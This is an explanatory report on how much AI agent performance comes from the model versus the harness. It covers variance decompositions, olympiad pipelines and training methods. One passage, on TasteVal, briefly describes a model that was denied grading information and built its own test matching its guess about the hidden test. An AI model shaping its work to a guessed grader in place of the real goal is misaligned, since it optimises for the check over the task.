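When a study covers many systems, researchers usually ask how much of the variation in scores goes with the model and how much with the harness. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of model *m* in harness *h* on run *s* as

*y*ₘₕₛ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕₛ.

Here μ is the average of all the scores, αₘ is the model's average minus μ, and βₕ is the harness's average minus μ. The interaction γₘₕ is the pair's average minus (μ + αₘ + βₕ), and εₘₕₛ is one run's score minus the pair's average. If every model runs equally often in every harness, the squares of αₘ, βₕ, γₘₕ and εₘₕₛ, summed over all runs, add up exactly to the total variation. Dividing each term's sum by that total gives its percentage of the variation.

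Squaring gives large effects extra weight, so these percentages differ from Shapley shares. For the first example above, the percentages are 38% for the model, 53% for the harness and just under 10% for the interaction.

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores, searching long patient histories and resolving insurance denials in a browser. They ran every combination three times, with the same time limits. On average the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

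This complete grid removes most confounding, but the result still depends on which models it includes. On the patient-history tasks, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model. When Wang and colleagues kept only three of the five models, the ratio rose to 1.45, which made the harness look more important than the model.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among models of similar ability. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal harness could not compress the history, retry failed tool calls or check results. The improved one added compression and retries, and the full one added checks after every step, detection of repeated actions and a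 way to return to earlier states.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance across harnesses for a given model averaged 18.48, which is 7.80 times the average variance across models for a given harness (2.37). In Wang and colleagues' terms, the harness accounts for 88% of the variation between these nine scores, the model for 3% and the interaction between the two for 9%.

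All nine combinations had the same tasks, step limit and software environment, so confounding is not the main worry. But Zhang and colleagues picked the three models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were close together, which almost guarantees a small model effect. The ratio also depends on the baseline, falling from 7.80 to about 3.3 without the deliberately bare minimal harness. Zhang and colleagues say the ratio is not universal and restrict their thesis to comparable models.

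They also count six reversals in the ranking of two models among nine comparisons, but several depend on a gap of half a point, which is one task in one of the two runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows how noisy a small grid can be. It compared three models and four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks and found that a single model's score differed by up to 0.267 between scaffolds. But rerunning one combination unchanged moved its score from 0.733 to 0.867.

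Zhang and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing a score describe the harness, and that anyone comparing models either use the same harness for all of them or test every model with every harness. Their results support this advice well. Zhang and colleagues are less convincing when they treat recovery from errors as a property of the harness and not of the model, because even when a harness returns an error message promptly, the model still has to work out what went wrong.

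### Leaderboards with missing combinations

Complete grids are expensive, so other researchers have used existing leaderboard results. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and concluded that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance for a given price than models do.

Gundlach and colleagues used a regression to predict the logit of each system's accuracy, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Price and benchmark alone accounted for about half the variation (adjusted R² = 0.519). The researchers then added a separate term for either each model or each scaffold, and the scaffold terms improved the fit more.

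The models came from four companies and a range of release dates, so this result does not depend on choosing models of nearly equal strength. However, the analysis probably favours the scaffolds because it controls for price. That control makes sense for a buyer, but to the extent that stronger models cost more, the price term absorbs part of their advantage.

The other feature is that scaffolds are confounded with benchmarks, since most scaffolds on the leaderboard run on only one. Gundlach and colleagues included benchmark terms so that scaffolds would not get credit for easy tasks. Even so, SWE-agent's term reflects only how well it suits software repairs, while each model has one term for all the benchmarks. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at browsing can therefore look average.

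Gundlach and colleagues usually used one generalist scaffold as the baseline, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. They acknowledge that many scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold matched the generalist scaffold's accuracy at about one-hundredth of the cost, which they compare to roughly two years of falling model prices.

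Kapoor and colleagues, who built the leaderboard, found that specialised scaffolds usually had higher accuracy too. CORE-Agent, whose prompts direct the model towards reproducing research papers, beat the generalist scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons, and SWE-agent beat it in 11 of 12 on software repairs. These results are evidence that specialised scaffolds helped the models of 2025, although Gundlach and colleagues note that many of the "specialist" scaffolds are quite general in design. Kapoor and colleagues also excluded a scaffold for airline customer service after finding that its worked examples included questions from the test. If they had kept it, its advantage would have counted as a contribution from the scaffold.

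The effect of a scaffold also often depended on the model. In web browsing, Claude models did better with BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found only a 58% chance that two models would keep the same order when both switched scaffolds.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyses a larger version of the same data, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, using a statistical method designed to handle missing combinations of model and scaffold. It finds a probability of about 50% that scaffolds vary more than models in their overall effect. Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, it does not control for price, so the two analyses measure slightly different things, but Gundlach and colleagues' ranking of scaffolds above models still looks fragile.

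The same analysis estimates how reliably a benchmark ranks models, as opposed to complete systems. With *n* tasks and *k* scaffolds,

reliability = *A* / (*A* + *B*/*n* + *C*/*k* + *D*/(*nk*)),

where *A* is the variance of lasting differences between models, *B* the interaction between models and tasks, *C* the interaction between models and scaffolds, and *D* the remaining noise. Adding tasks reduces *B*/*n* and *D*/(*nk*) but leaves *C*/*k* untouched. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153 with infinitely many tasks. Researchers would have to test the models in more scaffolds to learn much about the models themselves.

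### Shares within a scaffold

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) applied the Shapley rule to the parts of a scaffold. Liu tested all 32 on/off combinations of five components, using the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 100 HotpotQA questions that require combining several facts. The score, F1, measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

| Component | Shapley value |
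|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 |
| Instructions to reason step by step | +0.028 |
| Self-review after each step | +0.004 |
| Working memory | −0.016 |
| Instructions to plan | −0.029 |

Liu reports that tool use captures 70% of the scaffold's value. That percentage is tool use's value, 0.177, divided by 0.254, the sum of all five components' values with their minus signs ignored. With the signs included, the values add up to 0.164, which is the improvement from no components to all five, and tool use accounts for 108% of it. Neither percentage is a share of the whole system's ability, because the model stayed the same throughout.

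Liu tested every combination of components, so their effects are not confounded. The result depends on the model and the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same calculation gives tool use 55% of the credit. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on HotpotQA, adding the other four components to tool use made almost no difference. The result also depends heavily on the baseline, which had no tools. In a comparison between two scaffolds with the same tools, tool use would get no credit.

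### Variance and where an ability resides

Even a perfectly measured share of the variance would not show whether an ability comes from the model or the scaffold. Variance measures differences among the systems in a study, so an ability they all share adds nothing to it. The choice of model accounts for only 3% of the variation in Zhang and colleagues' grid because GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 all program well.

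Adding a fourth model to that grid with random, untrained weights, which would score zero in every harness, would raise the model's share of the variance from 3% to 98%. The other three models and the harnesses would be the same, and the programming knowledge in the trained weights would be just as important as before.

Scaffolds can also have large effects on particular systems even when they explain little of the overall variance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed 60,112 pass-or-fail results on safety tests and found that the scaffold's main effect explained only about 0.5% of the variance. Yet for one model on one benchmark, the scaffold changed the result by as much as 47.5 percentage points. The average effect was small because scaffolds helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others.

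A large effect from a harness also doesn't show that the harness contains scripts for a particular field. The additions in Zhang and colleagues' full harness, such as checking each step and noticing repeated actions, could help with almost any long task. The difference of up to 28 points that Starace reported on GAIA also came from general scaffolds.

Wang and colleagues' medical tests show how a general harness can have such an effect. None of their five harnesses was made for medicine. In the calculation and patient-history tasks, the harnesses differed mainly in the proportion of runs that produced an answer. For a given model, that proportion differed between harnesses by up to 0.54. On questions that every harness had answered, scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 in eight of ten comparisons.

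Wang and colleagues also built a small harness with parts they could switch off separately. In the browser tasks, the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 44% with the whole harness and about 5% without the part that summarises older history. The score fell because the history had outgrown the available space in 67 of 72 runs, not because the model had lost instructions for hospital administration. They had deliberately set a tight limit on that space to make summaries necessary. With the models' normal limits, the five full harnesses needed to summarise in only 2% to 5% of runs.

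### Isolating the model's part

Switching off summaries isolates one of the harness's jobs. An experiment can similarly isolate one of the model's jobs by giving the rest of the work to something that stays the same. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this method to measure how well models design experiments in AI research, separately from how well they write code.

The model being tested acts as the researcher. It reads the problem, describes an experiment in words, and decides what to try next after seeing the results. It cannot run the experiments itself. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, writes and runs the programs and reports the results. Other language models check the messages in both directions to keep the two roles apart. Each attempt can use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making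 a model resist hostile prompts.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the researcher's job with the same coding agent and the same limits, and took the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They then compared how much computing time a model and the baseline needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time.

A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Skill at writing code cannot explain this lead directly, because the same agent wrote the code in every case.

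Splitting the work might have held the models back, since the researcher never sees the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80 alone and 0.84 with the work split, a ratio of 1.05. The uncertainty in that ratio is large (0.69 to 1.67), so the split could still have had a moderate effect in either direction. The multipliers also apply only to this coding agent, and a weaker one might spoil subtle designs while carrying out simple ones correctly.

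The test isolates the design of experiments but does not show that models can invent new methods. None of the 540 final submissions from 18 models contained a structural component that was new to the research literature. Most of the stronger submissions combined known techniques, as did 72% of the human experts' submissions. None of the experts' submissions met the standard for invention either.

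Jaffe and Sherburn also removed some of the help that the task itself provided. The researcher normally receives a score for each solution it tries, but on four tasks they withheld these scores and did not say how they would grade the final result. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks were too few to rule out chance. The model often responded by building its own test from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test.

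## Hand-built strategies and general training in programming and mathematics contests

Any estimate of how much scaffolding contributes to performance applies to a particular set of models and scaffolds, and a later model may not need what people built for an earlier one. Programming and mathematics olympiads make it easy to follow how much scaffolding helps as models change, because they set new problems every year and score them strictly, and AI companies have tried both specialised systems and general models on them.

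In his well-known essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton looks back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He argues that in each field, researchers built their own knowledge into their programs, which helped at first but later held progress back. In his account, two general methods that could use more computation, search and learning, eventually did much better.

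### OpenAI's pipeline for the 2024 olympiad

In the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students have two five-hour sessions to solve six programming problems worth 100 points each. A problem has several subtasks with different limits on the input. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best score on each subtask counts.

In an example much easier than a real contest problem, a program is given a list of positive and negative numbers and must find the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of the list. The list has at most 100 numbers in the first subtask and up to 200,000 in the second. A program that tries every stretch earns the points for the first subtask. On the longest lists in the second, it would have to try 20 billion stretches and would run out of time, so that subtask requires a faster method.

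OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, the system the company ran in the 2024 contest. Its developers started from o1, a general model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and trained it further on hard programming problems. They then built a pipeline around it with five steps:

1. **Splitting.** The pipeline makes a separate version of the problem for each subtask, without the information about the others.
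2. **Sampling.** The model writes 10,000 solutions for each subtask.
3. **Clustering.** The model also writes programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input respects the subtask's limits. The pipeline collects 256 inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accept. It runs every solution on them and puts solutions with identical outputs in the same cluster.
4. **Ranking.** Each solution gets a score based on a learned scoring function, its errors on the generated inputs and any failures on the contest's public tests. A cluster's score is the average for its members, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it.
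5. **Submission.** The pipeline takes the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and submits the best solution from the best cluster. It stops working on a subtask once it has full marks.

Clustering is useful because correct programs all give the same outputs, while wrong ones often fail in different ways. Once the system has solved the subtask with short lists, the last step can also reject any program for long lists that gives different answers on short ones, because a correct program must work on both.

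This scaffold is domain-specific. Its designers knew how the olympiad awards points and tuned the penalties by simulating submissions on problems from earlier years. But it contains no algorithm for any problem, just as the panel in MAI-DxO contains no facts about any disease.

The system scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its solutions at random would have earned 156 points on average, so the selection steps added 57. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection, the system scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written programs worth at least 362 points, but the selection steps closed only about 28% of the gap between the random score and that total.

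A calculation shows why choosing was so hard. If one program in 2,000 solves a subtask, 10,000 independent attempts contain a correct one 99% of the time, but 50 picked at random contain one only 2.5% of the time.

OpenAI also measured each stage on past contests from CodeForces, a website that rates competitive programmers.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no training in long reasoning) | 808 | 11th |
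| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, further training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full pipeline | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The pipeline raised the rating by 407 points. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests, as any careful programmer would, accounted for 285 of those points, and the more elaborate steps added the other 122.

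### How o3 did without the pipeline

OpenAI later gave the same six olympiad problems to o3, the model in the last row of the table. Each prompt contained the whole problem, and OpenAI used no splitting, clustering or ranking. With the normal limit of 50 submissions, o3 scored 395.64, more than o1-ioi scored with 10,000.

The model did some of the pipeline's work within its own reasoning. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, like the one that tries every stretch in the list example. It then ran both programs on small random inputs and looked for differences in their outputs, which would reveal a bug before it submitted anything. OpenAI published one case in which o3 compared its two programs on random strings of up to four letters.

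According to OpenAI, this procedure emerged from reinforcement learning. Nobody wrote it into o3's scaffold. An attempt that includes a check is more likely to produce a correct program and so earn a reward. But human competitors also use this method and discuss it online, so o3 may have seen it in pretraining and learned from the rewards when to use it. The check requires writing and running code, which OpenAI had already trained the earlier o1 to do.

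*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* concludes that general training eliminated the need for the hand-engineered pipeline. o3 did reach a gold-medal score without it, but the comparison with o1-ioi changed the model as well as the pipeline, since o3 had more reinforcement learning and newer training data. o1-ioi scored 156 with random selection and 213 with the pipeline, while o3 scored 395.64 with a simple selection rule. There is no score for o3 with the full pipeline. If it were 450, for example, hand-built selection would still be useful.

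The o3 run also used scaffolding but, unlike the earlier system, none made specifically for the olympiad. OpenAI generated 1,024 solutions to each problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. This selection rule contains nothing about programming and would work just as well for proofs.

For IOI 2025, OpenAI used several general reasoning models, including the core model from its mathematics olympiad entry that summer, and a light scaffold to select answers. The Decoder (2025) reports that the system would have ranked sixth among about 330 human contestants. A month later, at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. The system's first answer was correct on 11 problems, and it needed nine submissions for the last. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI,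 quoted by Simon Willison (2025), said there was "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" and that the company had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, including one that no human team solved, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes a harder test, in which an OpenAI system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human finalist. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system consisted of a model and a small harness for using more computation. The system took hours to solve two of the problems, so it found those solutions through long search rather than quick recall.

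### NVIDIA's specialised system

The strongest recent case for specialisation comes from the 2026 olympiad. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA adapted two of its general models to programming contests. Nemotron-3-Nano has 30 billion weights and uses 3 billion of them for each token, while Nemotron-3-Ultra has 550 billion and uses 55 billion.

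The researchers collected 22,000 contest problems and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model from another company, to generate solutions that included its reasoning. They trained Nano on 1.2 million of these examples and Ultra on about 478,000. They then trained Nano with reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems, with a reward of 1 for a program that earned full marks and 0 for anything else. NVIDIA lacked the resources to run this stage for Ultra.

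When the models run, a procedure called GenCorrect organises their attempts in five rounds. In each round the model writes up to 200 programs, and the harness picks 10 that differ from one another. If *C* is the set of programs picked so far, the next pick is the program *c* that maximises

min [1 − sim(*c*, *z*)] over all *z* in *C*,

where sim measures how similar two programs are. In other words, the harness picks the program that is furthest from its nearest neighbour in the set. It groups the other programs around these picks and submits the most promising member of each group. The next round's prompt includes three of the earlier programs and the best score so far on each subtask, so that the model can work on the points it is still missing. Five rounds of 10 submissions use up the olympiad's allowance of 50.

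The table gives the scores out of 600 on the problems of IOI 2025, where a gold medal required 438.3.

| Stage | Nano | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| General model, one attempt | 130 | 273 |
| After training on worked solutions, one attempt | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 291 | (not done) |
| First round of GenCorrect | 361 | 344 |
| Fifth round of GenCorrect | 468 | 502 |

For Nano, specialised training added 161 points, nearly all from the worked solutions, and GenCorrect then added 177. Ficek and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning added so little because the model learns from a problem only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail, and because a single reward at the end of up to 255,000 tokens gives little indication of which steps were good.

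How much of the gain is credited to training and how much to GenCorrect depends on which is added first. The general Nano model also gains from more attempts, scoring 272 points instead of 130 when its best results from 200 attempts are counted. The 177 points do not measure the value of feedback alone, because the later rounds also add submissions. With no feedback and no limit on submissions, 200 attempts gave the specialised Nano 461 points and the specialised Ultra 505, almost the same as with GenCorrect. GenCorrect's main achievement was to reach those scores within 50 submissions.

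For IOI 2026, NVIDIA also retrained Ultra on solutions from GLM-5.2, another general model. It compressed Ultra's weights as well, which made the model run 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. In the final round the model wrote 1,000 programs instead of 200. To choose among them, the harness had the model write test generators, input checkers and a scoring script, much as o1-ioi's pipeline had done two years earlier.

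The system worked on the problems during the contest, before their public release. It had the same time and submission limits as the students and no internet access, but it ran on up to 760 graphics processors. It scored 535.4 points, above the gold threshold of 361.12 and the best human contestant's 498.27. NVIDIA ran the test itself, outside the official ranking and without supervision by the organisers.

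After the contest, the researchers ran the ordinary five-round GenCorrect five more times and got an average score of 521.72. The live score was about 14 points higher, but the five runs ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the difference may be chance. There is therefore little evidence that the special final round helped, and much more evidence that the training and GenCorrect itself did.

The specialised model, Ultra, also depended on a general model, GLM-5.2. In a single attempt at the 2025 problems, Ultra scored 45.5% before any contest training and 59.4% after learning from GLM-5.2's solutions, still below GLM-5.2's own 66.0%. Running GLM-5.2 in GenCorrect, with enough processors to finish in time, would show whether NVIDIA's training was necessary or its procedure was enough.

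### General models on the same problems

Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) reports how general models did on three years of olympiad problems, including those from 2026. Each model worked in OpenCode, with a C++ compiler and the files that contestants receive. It could write its own tests but received no feedback on its score, and it had to submit one final program per problem. These conditions are stricter than NVIDIA's, which allowed 50 scored submissions, although Vals AI tested the models after the contest.

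By November 19, two general models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a perfect average over the three years. That requires full marks on all 18 problems, so each scored 600 on the 2026 set, where NVIDIA's system scored 535.4. Gemini took about 24 minutes and $5.31 per problem. Vals AI says the models' training ended before the 2026 problems came out, and the models could not reach the internet, so they are unlikely to have copied the answers.

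NVIDIA's system may have been the best available in August, but three months later it was not. GPT-5.6 Sol may already have been better in August, since it belongs to a generation that OpenAI released before the olympiad. Its three-year average is 91.17%, so it must have scored at least 73.5%, or 441 points, in 2026, even if its scores in the other two years were perfect. That would have earned a gold medal with one program per problem, but the average doesn't show whether the model would have beaten 535.4.

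### From formal proofs to plain language

Mathematics followed a similar course. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Google DeepMind combined two specialised systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in the formal language of Lean, a proof assistant, after people had translated the problems into it. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry, using a language model and a program that deduces geometric facts from rules. Both systems learned a lot from training, but people supplied the division into fields, the formal language and the geometry rules. Together the systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, after two to three days of computation, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

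A year later, OpenAI and Google both used language models that read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Each solved five problems and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the gold threshold. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, whose announcement Willison quotes, said the company's model had no tools or internet access and kept to the human time limit. He credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and extra computation rather than a method made for the olympiad.

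Google's preparation was less general. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the company as saying that it trained Gemini with additional problem-solving and theorem-proving data and gave it more thinking time, a set of high-quality solutions to earlier problems, and general hints and tips. The solutions and hints are a domain-specific scaffold, like a skill file, but a much lighter one than a formal language and a geometry engine. The two companies' equal scores do not show that this help was worthless, because their models also differed.

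By 2026, the olympiad was too easy to separate the leading models. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that systems from Huawei and the social-media company Xiaohongshu scored 42 out of 42 under official grading. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants did so. The investor Deedy Das reported perfect scores for four more models, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) says that AI agents built on Claude graded those.

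In the test that bears most directly on scaffolding, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the six problems with no agent harness or tools, only an instruction to write a rigorous proof and a limit of 256,000 tokens. The model wrote four independent solutions to each problem, and a panel of three language models judged all 24 correct. Two of the judges were Claude models, so Anthropic also had human experts grade one preselected solution per problem. They gave each one 7 out of 7. One of the solutions had hit the token limit and needed another try at a lower effort setting, but Anthropic did not pick the best of many attempts. The model did not need the formal language, geometry program and days of search that had been necessary two years earlier.

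### From olympiads to open problems

A model could do well on olympiad problems, which have known solutions, by learning a stock of standard techniques. An open problem is a harder test. In 3-SAT, the input is a list of conditions such as "*A* or *B* or not *C*", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the *n* variables satisfies all of them. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that there is a constant *c* > 0 for which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case.

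In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an algorithm, with a proof checked in Lean, that refutes the hypothesis because its exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that an internal Claude research model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on October 16 without human input. OpenAI's model produced its refutation on the same day, and its result is stronger because the algorithm counts all the solutions instead of only determining whether one exists. Three scientists then spent ten days making OpenAI's proof easier to read, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

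Nobody knew the algorithm, so the central idea of this result cannot have come from a hand-written script like the restaurant script. It could still have come from a harness that people designed for research mathematics, with its own way of proposing, testing and discarding ideas, since such a harness can run without human input. The 2026 companies used Lean to verify their results, whereas AlphaProof could work only in Lean.

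Impagliazzo told The Standard (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026) that when people solve a problem, they also share the thinking that led to the solution, and that this thinking is often worth more than the solution. With a record of the search, readers could also see which steps came from the scaffold, as with Anthropic's CRISPR-like finding.

Anthropic gave more such detail about an earlier result, a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function, which an unreleased Claude model found in Claude Code. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked the model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematics to it. The model tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. Claude Code's designers had built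 its subagent and shell tools for software work.

### How far the bitter lesson applies

The history of hand-built strategies in these contests fits Sutton's lesson well. Subtask splitting, clustering and formal translation helped when models were weak, and later models won without them. However, the specialised systems did much of their work through search, which Sutton recommends. Writing 10,000 programs and keeping the best uses computation in place of human insight. Later systems had fewer hand-built rules for directing that computation, but they still searched, either through a small harness, as at AtCoder, or through the long reasoning of a model working alone.

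The lesson does not specify when general models will overtake specialised systems, so one win by a specialised system does not refute it. An organisation that needed the best possible result in August 2026 could reasonably have chosen NVIDIA's approach, even if general models later did better. Specialisation can also make a small model good enough, which matters to anyone who has to pay for the processors. Nano passed the 2025 gold threshold with only 3 billion active weights.

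The term "general training" also needs some care, because people choose the training data. Google added theorem-proving data for its 2025 entry, and a company can train a general model on thousands of contest problems without building anything for a particular contest. The model would then have learned the contest skill in its weights instead of relying on a scaffold, but that skill could still be separate from its other abilities. The results are therefore much better evidence against the scaffold view than for general capability over a collection of separately learned skills. The same OpenAI model reached gold level in both mathematics and programming in 2025, which is some evidence of a shared ability, but the two fields are closely related.

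Contests also suit training unusually well. A program can grade a solution in seconds, and the problem statement contains everything a contestant needs to know. Nobody can grade a film scene that way, so reinforcement learning has less feedback to learn from there. General training also cannot supply unpublished local rules, such as the hospital's rule on cancelled appointments.

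## Training a model field by field

No program can test whether a film scene works, but companies still train models on scenes. They collect scripts and pay people who know the field to write examples and grading standards. Because this work is done before anyone uses the model, its effects remain when an experiment removes the scaffold.

### How knowledge of a field gets into the weights

Developers first choose the text for pretraining. eWeek's *Training AI with 139,000 Scripts* (2024) reports that Apple, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia trained models on more than 139,000 film and television scripts without the writers' knowledge. If one script has the heading "INT. KITCHEN – NIGHT", the model might give "NIGHT" a probability of 1% after the dash early in training, and 50% after thousands of similar headings. It learns this pattern because people included scripts in the collection, without anyone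 writing a rule about how scene headings end.

Human-written examples come later, in instruction tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made them for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. One sample request is for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. A contractor writes the story, and training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the story more probable given the request and the story's earlier tokens. The full set had about 13,000 requests, so one story changes the weights very little, but it makes the model slightly more likely to write a complete story with the right events whenever someone asks for one.

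A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers. The Chinese-language report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) describes the experience of a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, on a rubric project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people on the project made up questions for a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

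Katya never saw what happened to her rubrics, but the usual method is simple. Suppose the request is for a bicycle advertisement, and a grading model finds that four attempts meet 40%, 60%, 80% and 60% of the criteria. In a common form of reinforcement learning, each attempt gets an advantage

*A* = (*r* − *r̄*) / σ,

where *r* is its score, *r̄* the average score and σ the standard deviation. Here *r̄* is 0.6 and σ is about 0.14, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, +1.4 and 0. Training makes the tokens of the best attempt more probable and those of the worst less probable. If all four had earned the same score, the rubric would have taught the model nothing.

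Models can now write rubrics too. *CARE-RL* (2026) describes a model that writes a rubric for each request and scores every candidate answer against it.

A reinforcement-learning environment consists of tasks and a way to score attempts. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built environments for six fields, including one for zebra puzzles, where clues about neighbours determine who lives in which house. They generated puzzles with known solutions and wrote a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0 for anything else. They ran a weak model and a strong model 16 times each on every task, and dropped tasks that the weak model solved at least 15 times, that the strong model never solved, or that the weak model solved more often than the strong one.

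After training on all six fields, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.4% on new zebra puzzles. Three models that started from the same weights but were trained on mathematics or mostly scientific questions scored 1% or less. Partly correct solutions earned credit, so scores that low suggest these models also had trouble with the answer format.

Each field needs its own way of checking answers. Cheng and colleagues checked mathematics answers against known solutions, ran test cases on code, and had a small model judge science answers. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a similar division, with separately trained reward models for answers that can take several valid forms.

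The puzzle generator, the checker and the rubric are all built by hand, but none of them is a script that runs when the model answers. Deleting them after training wouldn't change the model's answers, whereas deleting a skill file can change them at once. Knowledge learned in training is also harder to correct. A doctor who found a wrong rule in MYCIN could rewrite it, but nobody can identify the weights that came from Katya's rubric. Training can still produce something close to a script, because a model that sees the same question and answer often enough may memorise them.

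### The charge that staff wrote the answers

In March 2022 the economist Gary Smith argued that OpenAI's staff were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand. The blog post *is open ai cooking the books on gpt 3* (2022) quotes his argument at length. In January, Smith had asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. Its replies were contradictory, and one included a question about a TV. On March 18 it gave the same sensible answer twice. Several other answers improved between March 18 and 19. Smith knew about the 40 contractors and concluded that they had probably written good answers to the questions GPT-3 had got wrong.

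Smith later said this was a mistake, and an OpenAI spokesperson told the reporter Katyanna Quach that the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". A reader of the post repeatedly asked one of Smith's questions, whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, and got both good and bad replies. The program around GPT-3 picks tokens partly at random, so some answers would have improved overnight by luck, especially since Smith was repeating questions that had gone badly. The post's author thought OpenAI might also have updated the model without announcing it.

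The contractors' published work was quite different from patching. Besides writing examples, they ranked alternative answers to requests, and OpenAI trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 of them. A standard reward model gives answers *A* and *B* the scores *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ, and predicts that a person will prefer *A* with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)).

*A* should win about 88% of the time if it leads by two points. OpenAI then used the reward model to score InstructGPT's responses to 31,000 requests for which nobody had written an answer.

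The evaluation is better evidence against the charge than the company's denial is. Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on requests from customers whose data was not in the training set, and contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. Stored replies to old questions could not have produced that result. InstructGPT also answered questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either.

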